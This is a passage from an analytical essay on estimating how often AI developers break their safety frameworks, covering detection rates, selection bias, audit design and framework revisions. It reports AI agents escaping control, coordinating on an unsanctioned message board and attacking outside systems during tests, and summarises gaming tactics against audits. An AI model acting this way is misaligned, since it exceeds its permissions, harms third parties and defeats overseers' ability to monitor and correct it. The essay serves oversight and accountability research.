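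Planted violations could narrow the range at a lower cost, because the regulator decides how many there are. If an independent body planted 30 and the first team found 18 of them, the estimated detection rate would again be 60%, but the 95% interval would run from about 41% to 77%. The corrected total would then lie between about 23 and 44, still treating the team's count of 18 real violations as exact. The regulator would need to spread the planted violations over many audits so that they didn't outnumber the real ones. It would also have to assume that real violations are as easy to find as planted ones, though a developer with something to hide has a reason to make the real ones harder to find.

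## Estimating from leaks, complaints and incidents

Most researchers, journalists and campaigners can't audit an AI developer. They learn of a violation only if it becomes public through a leak, a complaint, a news report or an accident. In the invented industry, they know of four violations in 100 scope decisions. If they also knew what share of violations becomes public, they could estimate the total in one step:

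total violations = known violations / share that becomes public

| Share that becomes public | Estimated total | Range from chance alone |
|---|---|---|
| One in two | 8 | 4 to 16 |
| One in five | 20 | 7 to 47 |
| One in ten | 40 | 12 to 99 |

The last column gives the totals that could plausibly have produced four known violations, by the usual 95% standard, if the share is exactly right and violations surface independently. The worked example assumes that one in five violations surfaces, which gives a total of 20. Nobody has measured this share for AI developers. To do better than guess, an outsider has to work out why some violations surface and others don't.

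### Why public cases are a poor sample

Selection bias arises when the cases people see differ systematically from the ones they don't. Suppose two developers each commit five violations. Journalists and former staff watch one closely, so each of its violations has a 50% chance of becoming public. Few people watch the other, so each of its violations has a 5% chance. The closely watched developer will probably have two or three known violations. The obscure one has a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of having none, so it will usually look better even though both behaved equally badly.

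Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied all reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They found that detection relied on a range of groups, including employees, the media and industry regulators, rather than on obvious candidates such as investors and auditors. People were more likely to come forward if they had inside information or could earn a reward. Concern for reputation was generally a weak motive, except for journalists working on large cases. If AI is similar, a famous developer with thousands of current and former staff will have more of its violations exposed than a small one. But the study covers only reported frauds, so it can't show how many were never reported.

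Developers that publish a lot also open themselves to complaints. For example, The Midas Project could dispute xAI's release of Grok Code Fast 1 because xAI had published both a limit on dishonesty and the model's score.

Whether outsiders learn of a failure also depends on luck. If a model breaks into another organisation's computers during a test, the victim may notice and complain, but if the same model fails in a better-isolated test, only the developer's staff can report it. Even an incident with a victim can take months to surface. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that OpenAI agents hijacked a German website in May 2026 and that the public learned of it only in September, through Reuters.

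A developer with no known violations may therefore be compliant, or its violations may not have come to light. Suppose an outsider initially thinks a developer is equally likely to have committed five violations or none. If no violations surface at the closely watched developer, the probability that it has committed any falls from 50% to 3%. For the obscure developer, it falls only to 44%, so a clean record there is very weak evidence of compliance.

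### Weighting by the chance of exposure

One correction gives more weight to violations that were unlikely to become public. If *πᵢ* is the chance that violation *i* would surface, then:

estimated total = sum of 1/*πᵢ* over all known violations

Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting. The same formula applies to random audits, where the auditor sets the probabilities, but here the analyst has to estimate them from facts such as press coverage, the number of staff and how much the developer publishes.

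Suppose two of the four known violations happened at closely watched developers, where one in two violations surfaces, and two at obscure developers, where one in ten does. The estimate is 2 + 2 + 10 + 10 = 24 violations. The two at obscure developers contribute 20 of the 24, so the estimate depends mostly on the probability that is hardest to estimate. If only one in 20 violations surfaced at obscure developers, the estimate would be 44.

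The method assumes that every violation had some chance of exposure and that the analyst has estimated that chance correctly. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI developers. A wrongly cleared model that only a few staff use may have almost no chance of exposure, and known cases can't represent violations that never surface. Press coverage may help an analyst rank developers by how likely their violations are to be exposed, but it doesn't show whether the chance at a given developer is 50% or 10%.

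### Heckman's selection model

The economist James Heckman developed a different correction in the 1970s for problems such as estimating wages. Researchers observe wages only for people who work, and people who could earn only a little are less likely to work. The average wage among workers therefore overstates what people could earn on average.

Heckman's model has one equation for whether a case becomes visible and another for the outcome. For scope decisions, they could be:

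exposure: *s* = *Zγ* + *u*

conduct: *y* = *Xβ* + *ε*

Outsiders can judge a decision if *s* is above zero, and the decision is a violation if *y* is above zero. *Z* and *X* are facts about the decision and the developer, *γ* and *β* are their weights, and *u* and *ε* are chance variation. The important quantity is *ρ*, the correlation between *u* and *ε*. If *ρ* is positive, decisions that come to light for unexplained reasons also tend to be worse than expected, and if it is negative, developers are probably hiding their worst decisions.

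In Heckman's original version the outcome is an amount, such as a wage, and the average among visible cases is:

*Xβ* + *ρσλ*

Here *σ* is the spread of *ε*, and *λ*, which is calculated from the exposure equation, is larger for cases that were unlikely to become visible. Subtracting *ρσλ* removes the selection bias. Scope decisions are yes-or-no outcomes, so they need a different version of this correction, but the principle is the same.

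A list of scandals isn't enough for this model, because every case on it is a violation. Outsiders also need to know about decisions they examined and found compliant. Suppose they can judge 25 of the 100 decisions in the invented industry, and four of those are violations, a rate of 16%. The rate for all 100 decisions then depends on the correlation:

| Correlation between exposure and violations | Violation rate for all decisions |
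|---|---|
| 0.5 | About 6% |
| 0 | 16% |
| −0.5 | About 40% |

To estimate the correlation reliably, the analyst needs a variable that affects exposure but not conduct, and good ones are hard to find. Without one, the estimate depends almost entirely on the assumption that *u* and *ε* follow a bell-shaped curve.

| Candidate | Why it affects exposure | Why it may also be related to conduct |
|---|---|---|
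| Press coverage | More reporters are looking | Developers may take more care when reporters are watching |
| Number of former staff | More people could report a violation | People may leave because safety practices are poor |
| A quiet news day | Reporters have time to follow up a release | Developers choose their release dates |
| A new reward for whistleblowers | Staff gain from coming forward | Developers may behave better once they know about it |

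The reward is the most promising, because it can't have affected decisions developers made before its announcement. But a new law would probably apply to every developer at once, so an analyst would have to compare periods rather than developers, and press attention or the models might have changed between those periods.

### Violations that are both committed and caught

Economists who study fraud often use a model with fewer data requirements. An outsider sees a violation only if a developer commits it and somebody catches it:

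P(known violation) = P(committed) × P(caught, if committed)

Each probability has its own equation, as in detection-controlled estimation. Tax examiners and auditors record every case they examine, but nobody records which decisions the public has examined. If a decision has no known violation, the developer could have complied, people could have examined the decision and missed a violation, or nobody could have examined it.

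The known rate of 4% in the invented industry could come from a violation rate of 8% and a detection rate of 50%, from 20% and 20%, or from 40% and 10%. To choose between these, the analyst needs facts that affect only whether developers commit violations, or only whether somebody catches them. Most facts about AI developers affect both. For instance, a developer in a hurry may skip more assessments, and it also releases more models for outsiders to examine.

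Published estimates of how common corporate fraud is vary widely. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) compare several in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* They infer that 10–15% of companies commit fraud, based on Wang, Winton and Yu's model of 3,297 newly listed companies. Hahn and co-authors estimated that 15% of companies engage in serious accounting misconduct. Zakolyukina estimated that 73% of chief executives manipulate their accounts and that only 6% of this manipulation is discovered. Part of the gap arises because the researchers defined misconduct differently, but an AI regulator would find it hard to act on a method that could plausibly give either 10% or 73%.

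### What the collapse of Arthur Andersen revealed

Dyck and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by using an event that suddenly increased the chance of getting caught for some companies and not others. The accounting scandal at the energy company Enron in late 2001 destroyed the reputation of its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which had audited about a fifth of large listed US companies. Those companies had to find new auditors, who had good reason to search for anything Andersen had missed. Journalists and investors also looked for similar fraud among Andersen's former clients.

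The researchers compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. They counted only misconduct that began before December 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Nobody had expected Andersen to collapse, so companies couldn't have behaved better beforehand because of it. The share of misconduct that normally comes to light is then:

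detection rate = rate revealed at other companies / rate revealed at former Andersen clients

The table shows the results for four types of misconduct. The split between the two groups of companies follows from the totals and ratios in the paper.

| Type of misconduct | Former Andersen clients | Other companies | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud that an auditor revealed | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 29% |
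| Corrected accounts, excluding clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 34% |
| Securities fraud lawsuits | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 47% |
| Enforcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 52% |

Dyck and colleagues prefer the first two rows, because new auditors were well placed to find accounting problems but less likely to discover, say, a price-fixing agreement. Combining those rows gives a detection rate of 33%, with a 95% interval of 24% to 45%. In an average year, 3.4% of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing that share by the detection rate gives an estimate of about 10% for all securities fraud, detected or not, with an interval of 7% to 14%.

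The calculation rests on two assumptions. One is that Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent than other companies before the collapse. Dyck and colleagues checked this with eight measures of actual or suspected misconduct in 1998–2000, and Andersen's clients weren't worse on any of them by a statistically significant margin.

The other assumption is that the extra scrutiny revealed all the misconduct at former Andersen clients. It probably didn't, since about a quarter of the clients that changed firms kept the same audit partner, who had moved with them. If the scrutiny revealed only 80% of the misconduct, the normal detection rate would be about 27% instead of 33%. The Enron scandal probably increased scrutiny of other companies too, which would also make the 33% too high. Dyck and colleagues therefore describe their estimate of hidden fraud as a minimum.

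That description holds only if the extra cases were real. Nervous new auditors may have insisted on corrections that other auditors would have thought unnecessary, in which case the figures overstate how much was hidden. The fraud cases were also allegations that companies settled out of court, so nobody had proved intent.

The researchers repeated the comparison for 2004–2006, when the special scrutiny should have faded. In those years, the two groups had almost the same rates of enforcement and corrected accounts. For lawsuits, the ratio was 63%, which is not statistically different from 100% but isn't far from the original 47%. Leaving out particular industries usually changed little, but leaving out communications and transport companies doubled the ratio for fraud that auditors revealed, from 29% to 59%. There were only 21 such cases, so a change that large isn't surprising. The study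 is good evidence that a lot of fraud stayed hidden, but weaker evidence for any exact share.

Applying the 33% to the invented industry would turn its four known violations into an estimated 12. But listed companies publish audited accounts, and specialist law firms look for grounds to sue whenever a share price falls sharply. Scope decisions get much less routine scrutiny, so the share of violations that becomes public is probably lower than a third. This makes one in five a more reasonable assumption than one in two, but doesn't confirm that one in five is correct.

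### Has any AI episode had the same effect?

The closest candidate is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. According to the California Attorney General's complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Researchers, reporters, legislators and prosecutors then started asking what else had gone wrong.

OpenAI invited two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The evidence was unusually detailed. OpenAI first supplied about 285 agent transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion.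 After the investigators pointed out gaps, it supplied a broader set of 1,196. METR estimates that the agents in the final set produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

The investigators therefore saw nearly all of one incident, but they couldn't count others. OpenAI set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The questions didn't cover whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the safeguards worked or how well OpenAI had investigated. Mission Local notes that OpenAI had acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, and it stands by its conclusions. But it acknowledges that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some judgement calls about drafting and redactions.

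At a hearing in August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. An analyst who relied on mandatory incident reports would therefore have missed the best-known AI incident of the year.

The state learned more by investigating. The Attorney General opened a formal investigation in September 2026, served a subpoena at the end of that month and sued on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), a press release, states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. If investigators had a list of those incidents, they could calculate what share had not already become public, at least for one kind of failure at one company. According to the complaint, OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about "the full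 universe of incidents known to the company", and answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes the state's account of its conduct. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a statement in which the company points to the reports it has published and complains that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem "identified by every major AI lab". This is partly an argument about selection bias, and it is fair. OpenAI's total of 80 came out under pressure from a prosecutor, and no other developer is known to have faced the same questions. We therefore can't conclude from this number that OpenAI loses control of its agents more often than its competitors do.

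No one can add the 80 incidents to a count of missed duties either, because an agent can escape from a test even if the developer did everything its framework required, and a developer can skip a required assessment without any incident. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation, so a court may eventually have to count violations, but of consumer protection law rather than OpenAI's safety framework.

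Anthropic's response is more like the Andersen case, because another company's failure prompted it. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own past cybersecurity tests for similar behaviour. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), it reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that its models had compromised systems at three organisations. Infosecurity Magazine reports that this search missed a fourth incident, which Anthropic disclosed in September. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others.

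The first search therefore found three of the four incidents now known, or 75%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 99%, and the calculation leaves out any incident that both searches missed. Anthropic disclosed all four only after another company's crisis led it to look, which may matter more than the 75% figure.

Anthropic also gave outside investigators better terms. It agreed to let METR examine transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The investigation is to last eight weeks and can be extended. Access like this could reveal a broader pattern, but the agreement concerns incidents during tests, not whether Anthropic applied its framework to the right models.

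Neither company's experience allows a comparison like the one Dyck and colleagues made. Andersen's former clients faced much more scrutiny than other companies, whereas the Hugging Face attack put pressure on every leading AI developer at once. Anthropic also did the first searches itself. A crisis at an outside testing company that worked for only some developers would be a closer match. Its clients would come under suspicion because they had hired it, and outsiders could compare them with other developers.

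### Why incidents lead investigators to unusual developers

An investigation that follows a failure is a targeted audit. Suppose half the developers in an industry commit violations in 5% of their decisions and the other half in 35%. If they all make the same number of decisions, the average rate is 20%. If each violation is equally likely to cause a public incident, seven out of eight incidents will happen at the developers with the 35% rate. Investigators who visit a developer after each incident, and measure its violation rate perfectly, will find 31% on average.

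The estimate can also be too low. A developer that has just had a public failure will probably be more careful for a while, so its latest decisions may look better than its usual ones. Investigators can reduce this problem by counting only violations that began before the crisis, as Dyck and colleagues did. They can't fix the more basic problem that serious failures often happen at developers with the most capable models and the most ambitious tests. Such a developer may commit more violations than others, or it may only have more opportunities for a violation to cause visible damage.

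### How much a dozen developers can support

All these corrections compare cases with different chances of exposure. For AI, those chances depend mostly on the developer, so an analyst has about a dozen useful comparisons, however many decisions each company makes. Dyck and colleagues had data on 2,757 companies, and their preferred estimate used 21 frauds that auditors revealed and 168 corrected accounts. Even then, the interval for the detection rate ran from 24% to 45%.

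A small version of their method shows the difference. Suppose a scandal exposes every violation at three of the twelve developers in the invented industry. Those three made 25 of the 100 decisions, and two of the four known violations happened there. The other two are among the remaining 75 decisions. The detection rate is then:

(2/75) / (2/25) = 33%

This matches the result for corporate fraud and implies 8 violations in total. But the 95% interval for the rate runs from 2% to more than 100%, so almost any rate is consistent with the data. A third known violation at the scrutinised developers would raise the estimated total from 8 to 12.

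The other methods would do no better. An analyst could probably get an estimate by fitting a Heckman model to a dozen developers, but it would depend mainly on the assumed shape of the curves. A model of both violations and their detection would have the same weakness. Weighting needs less data, but only because the analyst supplies the chances of exposure.

An outsider can still report the calculation honestly by publishing several totals, such as 8, 20 and 40, each with the share it assumes. Readers can then see how much the total depends on that share. The total of 20 is close to the random audit's estimate of 18 but doesn't confirm that estimate, because assuming a different share would have given a very different total.

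Watchdog groups could improve future estimates by recording every decision they check, including the compliant ones, and by checking obscure developers as routinely as famous ones. Random audits would help even more. If auditors recorded which of the violations they found were already public, they could estimate the share of violations that becomes public instead of assuming it.

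## How the measured rate can change while conduct stays the same

Suppose the developers in the invented industry make the same 100 scope decisions next year, but first raise their capability thresholds. If the new thresholds permit 12 of the 18 estimated violations, the compliance gap under the own-rule standard falls from 18 to 6 per 100 decisions, even though the public is no safer.

Estimates of the tax gap have a similar limitation, because they leave out legal tax avoidance. But unlike a taxpayer, who can at most lobby for a loophole, an AI developer can write one into its own framework.

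A developer that adopts a stricter framework takes on more duties that it could fail to meet, so its measured violation rate may rise even if its models become safer. A ranking based only on broken commitments would therefore favour developers that make few of them.

### A missed deadline and a longer one

Anthropic's first framework required it to test its models every three months. In October 2024, it disclosed on its framework updates page (Anthropic, 2026) that its latest tests had finished three days late. It also introduced a new version of the framework that extended the interval to six months. An auditor would code the late tests as "not met" under the old version, but the same schedule would comply with the new one.

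Anthropic said the short interval had led to rushed, lower-quality testing. This is plausible, since hurried testers are more likely to miss a dangerous ability. The company also voluntarily disclosed this shortfall and three others, and judged that all four posed minimal risk. It concluded that it needed a more flexible framework and better tracking of its own compliance. Better tracking could improve its conduct, but more flexibility would lower its measured violation rate even if it did nothing differently.

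### Anthropic's 2026 revisions

Anthropic made a much larger change on 24 February 2026. The previous version of its policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept risks "below acceptable levels". Version 3.0, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Those recommendations now include security strong enough to resist theft by hostile states. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, but it calls these "not hard commitments", so missing one isn't a violation.

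Changing a threshold can change the measured compliance rate. Under Anthropic's old framework, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to explain in detail how it had reduced the risk of misalignment. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but that ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective. On 24 February, version 3.0 of the framework replaced the threshold with a much higher one, the ability to compress two years of past AI progress into one year. Wrongly clearing a model under the old threshold would have been a violation, but the same mistake under the new framework might break no rule.

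The timing is only weak evidence that the difficult decision prompted the change. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky writes that he had been pushing for the revision for about a year. Anthropic also published a report on Opus 4.6's sabotage risks even though it had decided the threshold didn't apply.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite: it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. It had considered defining those safeguards so that compliance would be easy, but decided that this would undermine the framework's purpose. The rewrite also makes compliance easier, but readers can at least see what the company no longer promises.

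Karnofsky argues that people should judge such changes on their merits and not assume that a weaker commitment is worse. He expects Anthropic to report risks more honestly now that admitting them no longer triggers a pause. If he is right, Anthropic will wrongly clear fewer models, and part of any fall in its measured rate will come from better conduct.

Gallagher considers Anthropic's case the most important of the four in the article, because current laws can't prevent a developer from changing its rules. Williams and Freund, who support much of the revision, point out that the old framework already had an escape clause, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones was about to cross a threshold. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without adding the new reports.

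Williams and Freund also observe that Anthropic didn't lower any safeguards already in place. The revision therefore changed what the company had promised for the future but not what it was doing at the time. An analyst can't compare an own-rule rate for Anthropic from 2025 with one from late 2026 without accounting for the change in the rules.

Anthropic issued four more versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* by 8 July 2026, some stricter and some looser. In April it gave the trust that oversees the company the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. In July, according to the policy's list of changes, it narrowed the threshold for automated research again. A model no longer crosses the threshold if overall AI progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools.

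### Separate frameworks for the law

SB 53 requires developers to follow the framework they publish under the law, but it doesn't stop them from having another. Anthropic announced in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) that a new Frontier Compliance Framework would serve as its framework under SB 53. Its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what Anthropic considers best practice. Anthropic later said it wanted to keep the voluntary document focused on its most important measures rather than expand it to cover every legal obligation.

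The legal document covers cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological threats, which the voluntary one no longer does. But Gallagher, who criticises the legal document's lack of binding safeguards, expects Anthropic would pass an audit against it because the company designed it to be easy to meet.

Anthropic wrote when it published its compliance framework that SB 53 ensures that companies can't abandon their transparency practices "quietly". Two months later, it dropped the commitment to pause from its voluntary framework. It did so openly and gave its reasons, which is consistent with its earlier statement. But the change shows that the law does little to protect promises a developer makes outside its compliance framework.

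OpenAI has a similar arrangement. When it introduced the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI (2026) said that its older Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. Using two documents is sensible if the company follows both equally carefully.

In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises "appropriate" safeguards and promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but it doesn't assign specific safeguards to each tier. The framework covers internal models only "in some cases". The Preparedness Framework, by contrast, lists specific safeguards for each threshold, and its wording caused the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. If a similar dispute arose now, OpenAI could argue that the law doesn't require it to follow the Preparedness Framework.

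If an auditor checked only the legally binding framework, a developer could lower its measured violation rate by moving a duty into a voluntary one. The auditor should therefore code each decision against every framework the developer has publicly promised to follow, count a breach of any of them as a violation, and record whether that framework is legally binding.

### Coding the same decisions twice

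An auditor can distinguish looser rules from better conduct by coding each decision twice, once by the developer's own rules and once by a single standard that applies to all developers and stays the same when they revise their frameworks. Statisticians measure inflation similarly, by pricing the same basket of goods each year.

Suppose the reference rule happens to match the original thresholds in the invented industry, so that both rates start at 18 per 100. A fall in the own-rule rate to 6 could then have several explanations:

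| What developers did | Own-rule rate | Fixed-standard rate |
|---|---|---|
| Loosened their rules to permit 12 violations | 6 | 18 |
| Met 12 duties they had previously missed | 6 | 6 |
| Met eight of those duties and loosened the rules on four others | 6 | 10 |

In the last row, the own-rule rate falls by 12 and the fixed-standard rate by 8. Better conduct accounts for 8 of the 12 and looser rules for the other 4. The split would be less exact with real data, because a reference rule would never match every developer's original framework.

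The second coding should add little to the cost of most audits, because the auditor has already collected the evidence. It costs more when the reference rule requires a test the developer never ran.

### Who could write the reference rule

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy suggests that outside bodies should ultimately decide which developers must show that their systems are safe, and whether their arguments are good enough. In the shorter term, it suggests that standards organisations or auditors could do this voluntarily.

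Besides a board like the one for accounting standards, Gallagher describes Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark's proposal for regulatory markets. The government would decide what outcomes it wants, and licensed private bodies would compete to develop ways of achieving them. Competition might produce better methods, but developers who could choose their licensed body would have a reason to choose the most lenient one. To measure compliance, the government would need to pick one rule and apply it to everyone.

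METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) provides part of a usable text. It is a framework for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the EU's Code of Practice, and anyone can use it freely. It still contains placeholders, and METR doesn't present it as an ideal framework, so a public body would have to fill in the thresholds and consult developers and critics.

A reference rule used only for measurement needs no legal force, so it should be easier to agree on than a regulation. AI changes quickly, which is a good reason not to punish developers for departing from the rule, but a much weaker reason not to count how often they do.

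### What a fixed standard gets wrong

A fixed standard would count some good decisions as failures. A developer might protect the public just as well by a method the rule doesn't mention. A rule written for companies that control access to their models may also be a poor fit for companies that publish model weights.

Rules also become outdated. Anthropic's 2023 framework required stronger safeguards once a model reached a specified level of ability to copy itself and operate independently. A year later the company decided that this level wasn't dangerous enough to need them. It also dropped a requirement for a numerical safety margin between current models and the next threshold, because nobody could yet calculate one with confidence. Anyone still applying the 2023 rules would record failures on both points. Those rules also contain no duties for dangers recognised later, so they could be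 too lenient as well as too strict.

The own-rule standard is fairer for deciding whether a developer broke its word, because it holds the developer only to promises it made. The fixed standard is better for comparing developers or years. An auditor should publish both rates and call a failure under the fixed standard a "shortfall" rather than a violation.

The auditor should also publish a log of revisions, so that readers can see why the two rates diverge. Four of Anthropic's changes could appear in it like this:

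| Date | Change | Effect on the own-rule standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Interval between tests extended from three months to six | Looser |
| February 2026 | Commitment to pause dropped | Looser |
| February 2026 | Regular risk reports required | Stricter |
| July 2026 | Threshold for automated research narrowed | Looser |

The log should include the old and new wording, the developer's reason, and any missed duty or borderline model from shortly before the change. Most usefully, it should include the number of audited decisions that would be coded differently under the new wording. The auditor can't rely on developers' own descriptions of a change for this count. Anthropic wrote on its web page that neither of its April clarifications significantly changed the substance of its framework, but the framework's list of changes mentions "some substantive changes" to one threshold.

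Auditors also need to know which version was in force on a given day. Anthropic promises to publish each new version by the date it takes effect. OpenAI promises to publish material updates to its legal framework within 30 days, which is all SB 53 requires, so outsiders might judge OpenAI by an outdated version for a month. Developers could solve this by giving the auditor a dated copy of each version before using it.

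### When a violation pays

Audits affect conduct as well as measuring it, because they change what a developer risks by breaking its rules. Economists describe this kind of situation as an inspection game. A developer that considers only money will comply if:

gain from the violation < audit probability × detection rate × penalty

In the invented industry, auditors examine 30 of the 80 decisions in which a developer said it had no obligation, so the audit probability is 0.375. The second look at the files gave an estimated detection rate of 0.6. With SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million, the expected penalty is:

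0.375 × 0.6 × $1,000,000 = $225,000

A developer earning $20 billion a year, roughly the annual rate Gallagher reports for Anthropic, takes in $225,000 about every six minutes. Revenue isn't profit, but releasing a model even a day earlier could easily be worth more than that. The real expected penalty is probably below $225,000, because the calculation assumes the Attorney General sues over every violation the auditors find and always wins the maximum.

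More audits alone can't deter a violation worth $10 million. If auditors examined every decision, the expected penalty would be $600,000, and if they also caught every violation, it would be $1 million. At the original audit and detection rates, the penalty would have to exceed $44 million. The EU's maximum fine is high enough. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the fine would be 3% of that, or $600 million, which gives an expected penalty of $135 million. But that fine is for breaking the AI Act, and a developer can break its own framework without breaking the Act.

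In the textbook version of the game, the regulator also decides whether auditing is worth the cost. If developers always complied, the regulator could save money by not auditing, and developers would again benefit from violations. In the usual solution, the regulator audits at random and some developers still risk a violation. A regulator can do better by publicly committing to an audit rate and keeping to it even when it has found few violations lately.

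*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) analyses a game with this kind of commitment. In its example, a loan applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or exaggerate their assets at a cost of 0.2. If caught, they lose the loan, worth 1, and pay a penalty of 1. With a 5% chance of detection, cheating costs 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant cheats. At 40% it costs 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential instead. Half of the deterrent is the loss of the loan. Similarly, a regulator that could make a developer withdraw a model until it had applied the missing safeguards might deter more violations than one that could only impose a small fine.

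Very high fines with rare audits could deter as effectively as moderate fines with frequent audits. But when auditors sometimes accuse honest people, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that, in their model, society does better with more detection and milder penalties. This applies to AI because safety frameworks are vague enough for an honest developer to misread. Penalties also deter honest mistakes less than deliberate violations, although they may encourage developers to check their decisions more carefully.

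### Reputation and liability

The fine may be the smallest part of what a developer risks. If a violation becomes public, customers may leave, staff may resign, and victims of an accident may use the broken promise as evidence in a lawsuit. These costs add to the fine on the right-hand side of the inequality. If they came to $50 million in the invented industry, the expected cost of a violation would rise from $225,000 to about $11.5 million.

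Nobody has measured these reputational harms for AI developers, and the evidence is mixed. Karnofsky thinks that embarrassment, annoyed managers and poor performance reviews give Anthropic's staff a strong reason to meet public goals. But xAI published a score that exceeded its own limit and released the model anyway, so the prospect of criticism doesn't deter every developer. Reputational harm also depends on publicity. An audit that publishes only an industry-wide rate wouldn't embarrass any single developer, so the regulator should name developers in confirmed cases, even if it has too little data to rank them.

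When developers write their own rules, they can avoid higher penalties by weakening the rules instead of complying. Suppose complying with a rule would cost a developer $10 million, and weakening it would bring criticism that costs the developer $2 million. If the expected penalty is $225,000, the developer breaks the rule. If the expected penalty were a hundred times higher, or $22.5 million, the developer would weaken the rule instead. The own-rule rate for that rule would fall to zero, and the regulator might conclude that the higher penalty had worked.

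### How developers may react to audits

Some reactions to audits are welcome. The Danish taxpayers reported more income after an audit, and Gujarat's factories cut their pollution when their auditors became more honest. Something similar may happen inside AI companies. After Anthropic published a report on its safeguards in 2025, staff who discussed changing them often objected that "we'll have to explain why in our next update on that report", according to Karnofsky.

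Other reactions raise the measured compliance rate without changing conduct. In *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) simulated a company that reports a figure to a regulator 12 times and can manipulate it in several ways. Three of these have close equivalents in AI audits.

The simplest strategy is to behave well only when an audit is due. With four audits on dates known in advance, the simulated company reported honestly on those dates and overstated its figure by five percentage points on the other eight, and no audit caught it. When the regulator chose the dates at random and kept them secret, it caught the company in all 30 runs, whether the company overstated every time or tried to guess the dates.

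The company could also provide less evidence. By cutting its sample from 1,000 cases to 100, it widened the margin of error from about 3 points to about 10, so the regulator no longer noticed a five-point overstatement. An AI developer could get a similar result by keeping fewer records, which would force the auditor to code more decisions as disputed. In the simulation, requiring a minimum sample size exposed the problem at the first audit, but Burnat and Davidson note that this rule would also flag an honest company with few cases. The auditor of an AI developer could require a minimum set of records for each decision, with a shorter list for minor updates.

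Finally, the company could calculate its figure in five defensible ways and report the highest, which overstated the true figure by about 4.5 points on average. A developer could do the same with a term like "material increase in performance" by choosing a different test for each model.

The simulation shows that these methods can work, but not how often real companies use them. The company followed programmed strategies and had no costs or profits to weigh. Still, each reaction would affect the published rates differently, which gives an auditor some chance of recognising it:

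| Reaction | Own-rule rate | Fixed-standard rate | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better compliance | Falls | Falls | None needed |
| Looser or vaguer promises | Falls, or more cases become disputed | Stays the same | Fixed standard and log of revisions |
| Good conduct only when an audit is due | Falls misleadingly | Falls misleadingly | Secret, random timing |
| Fewer records | More cases become disputed | More cases become disputed | Minimum records for each decision |

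Auditors should randomly select the period they examine as well as the cases. If they always examined decisions made in January, a developer could postpone a doubtful release until February. Anthropic's July revision lets its risk reports describe the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication. The company reasonably wants time to write thorough reports, but a developer that picks the date can pick one when little was happening. The auditor should choose the date at random after it has passed.

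The best protection against flexible definitions is to fix them before each audit year. The developer would state in writing what it counts as an update, which tests show a material increase, and how it reads any ambiguous terms. It could still strengthen its safeguards at any time. If it changed its framework during the year, the own-rule coding would follow the new version from that day, while the fixed-standard coding would stay the same.

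Freezing definitions for too long would preserve mistakes. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research twice in the five months after introducing it, because the earlier wording didn't express what the company meant. The auditor could therefore update the reference rule every few years and code one year's decisions under both the old and new versions. The difference between the two results would show how much the update itself changed the fixed-standard rate.

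## Combining the results and reporting the uncertainty

The methods described so far each give one number for the invented industry. Together they put its compliance gap between 25% and 42%, compared with a naive rate of 4%.

| Step | Violations | Decisions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly known violations | 4 | 100 | 4% |
| Projected from the random audits | 18 | 100 | 18% |
| Corrected for violations that auditors missed | 30 | 100 | 30% |
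| With 20 undeclared decisions, if all met their duties | 30 | 120 | 25% |
| With 20 undeclared decisions, if none did | 50 | 120 | 42% |

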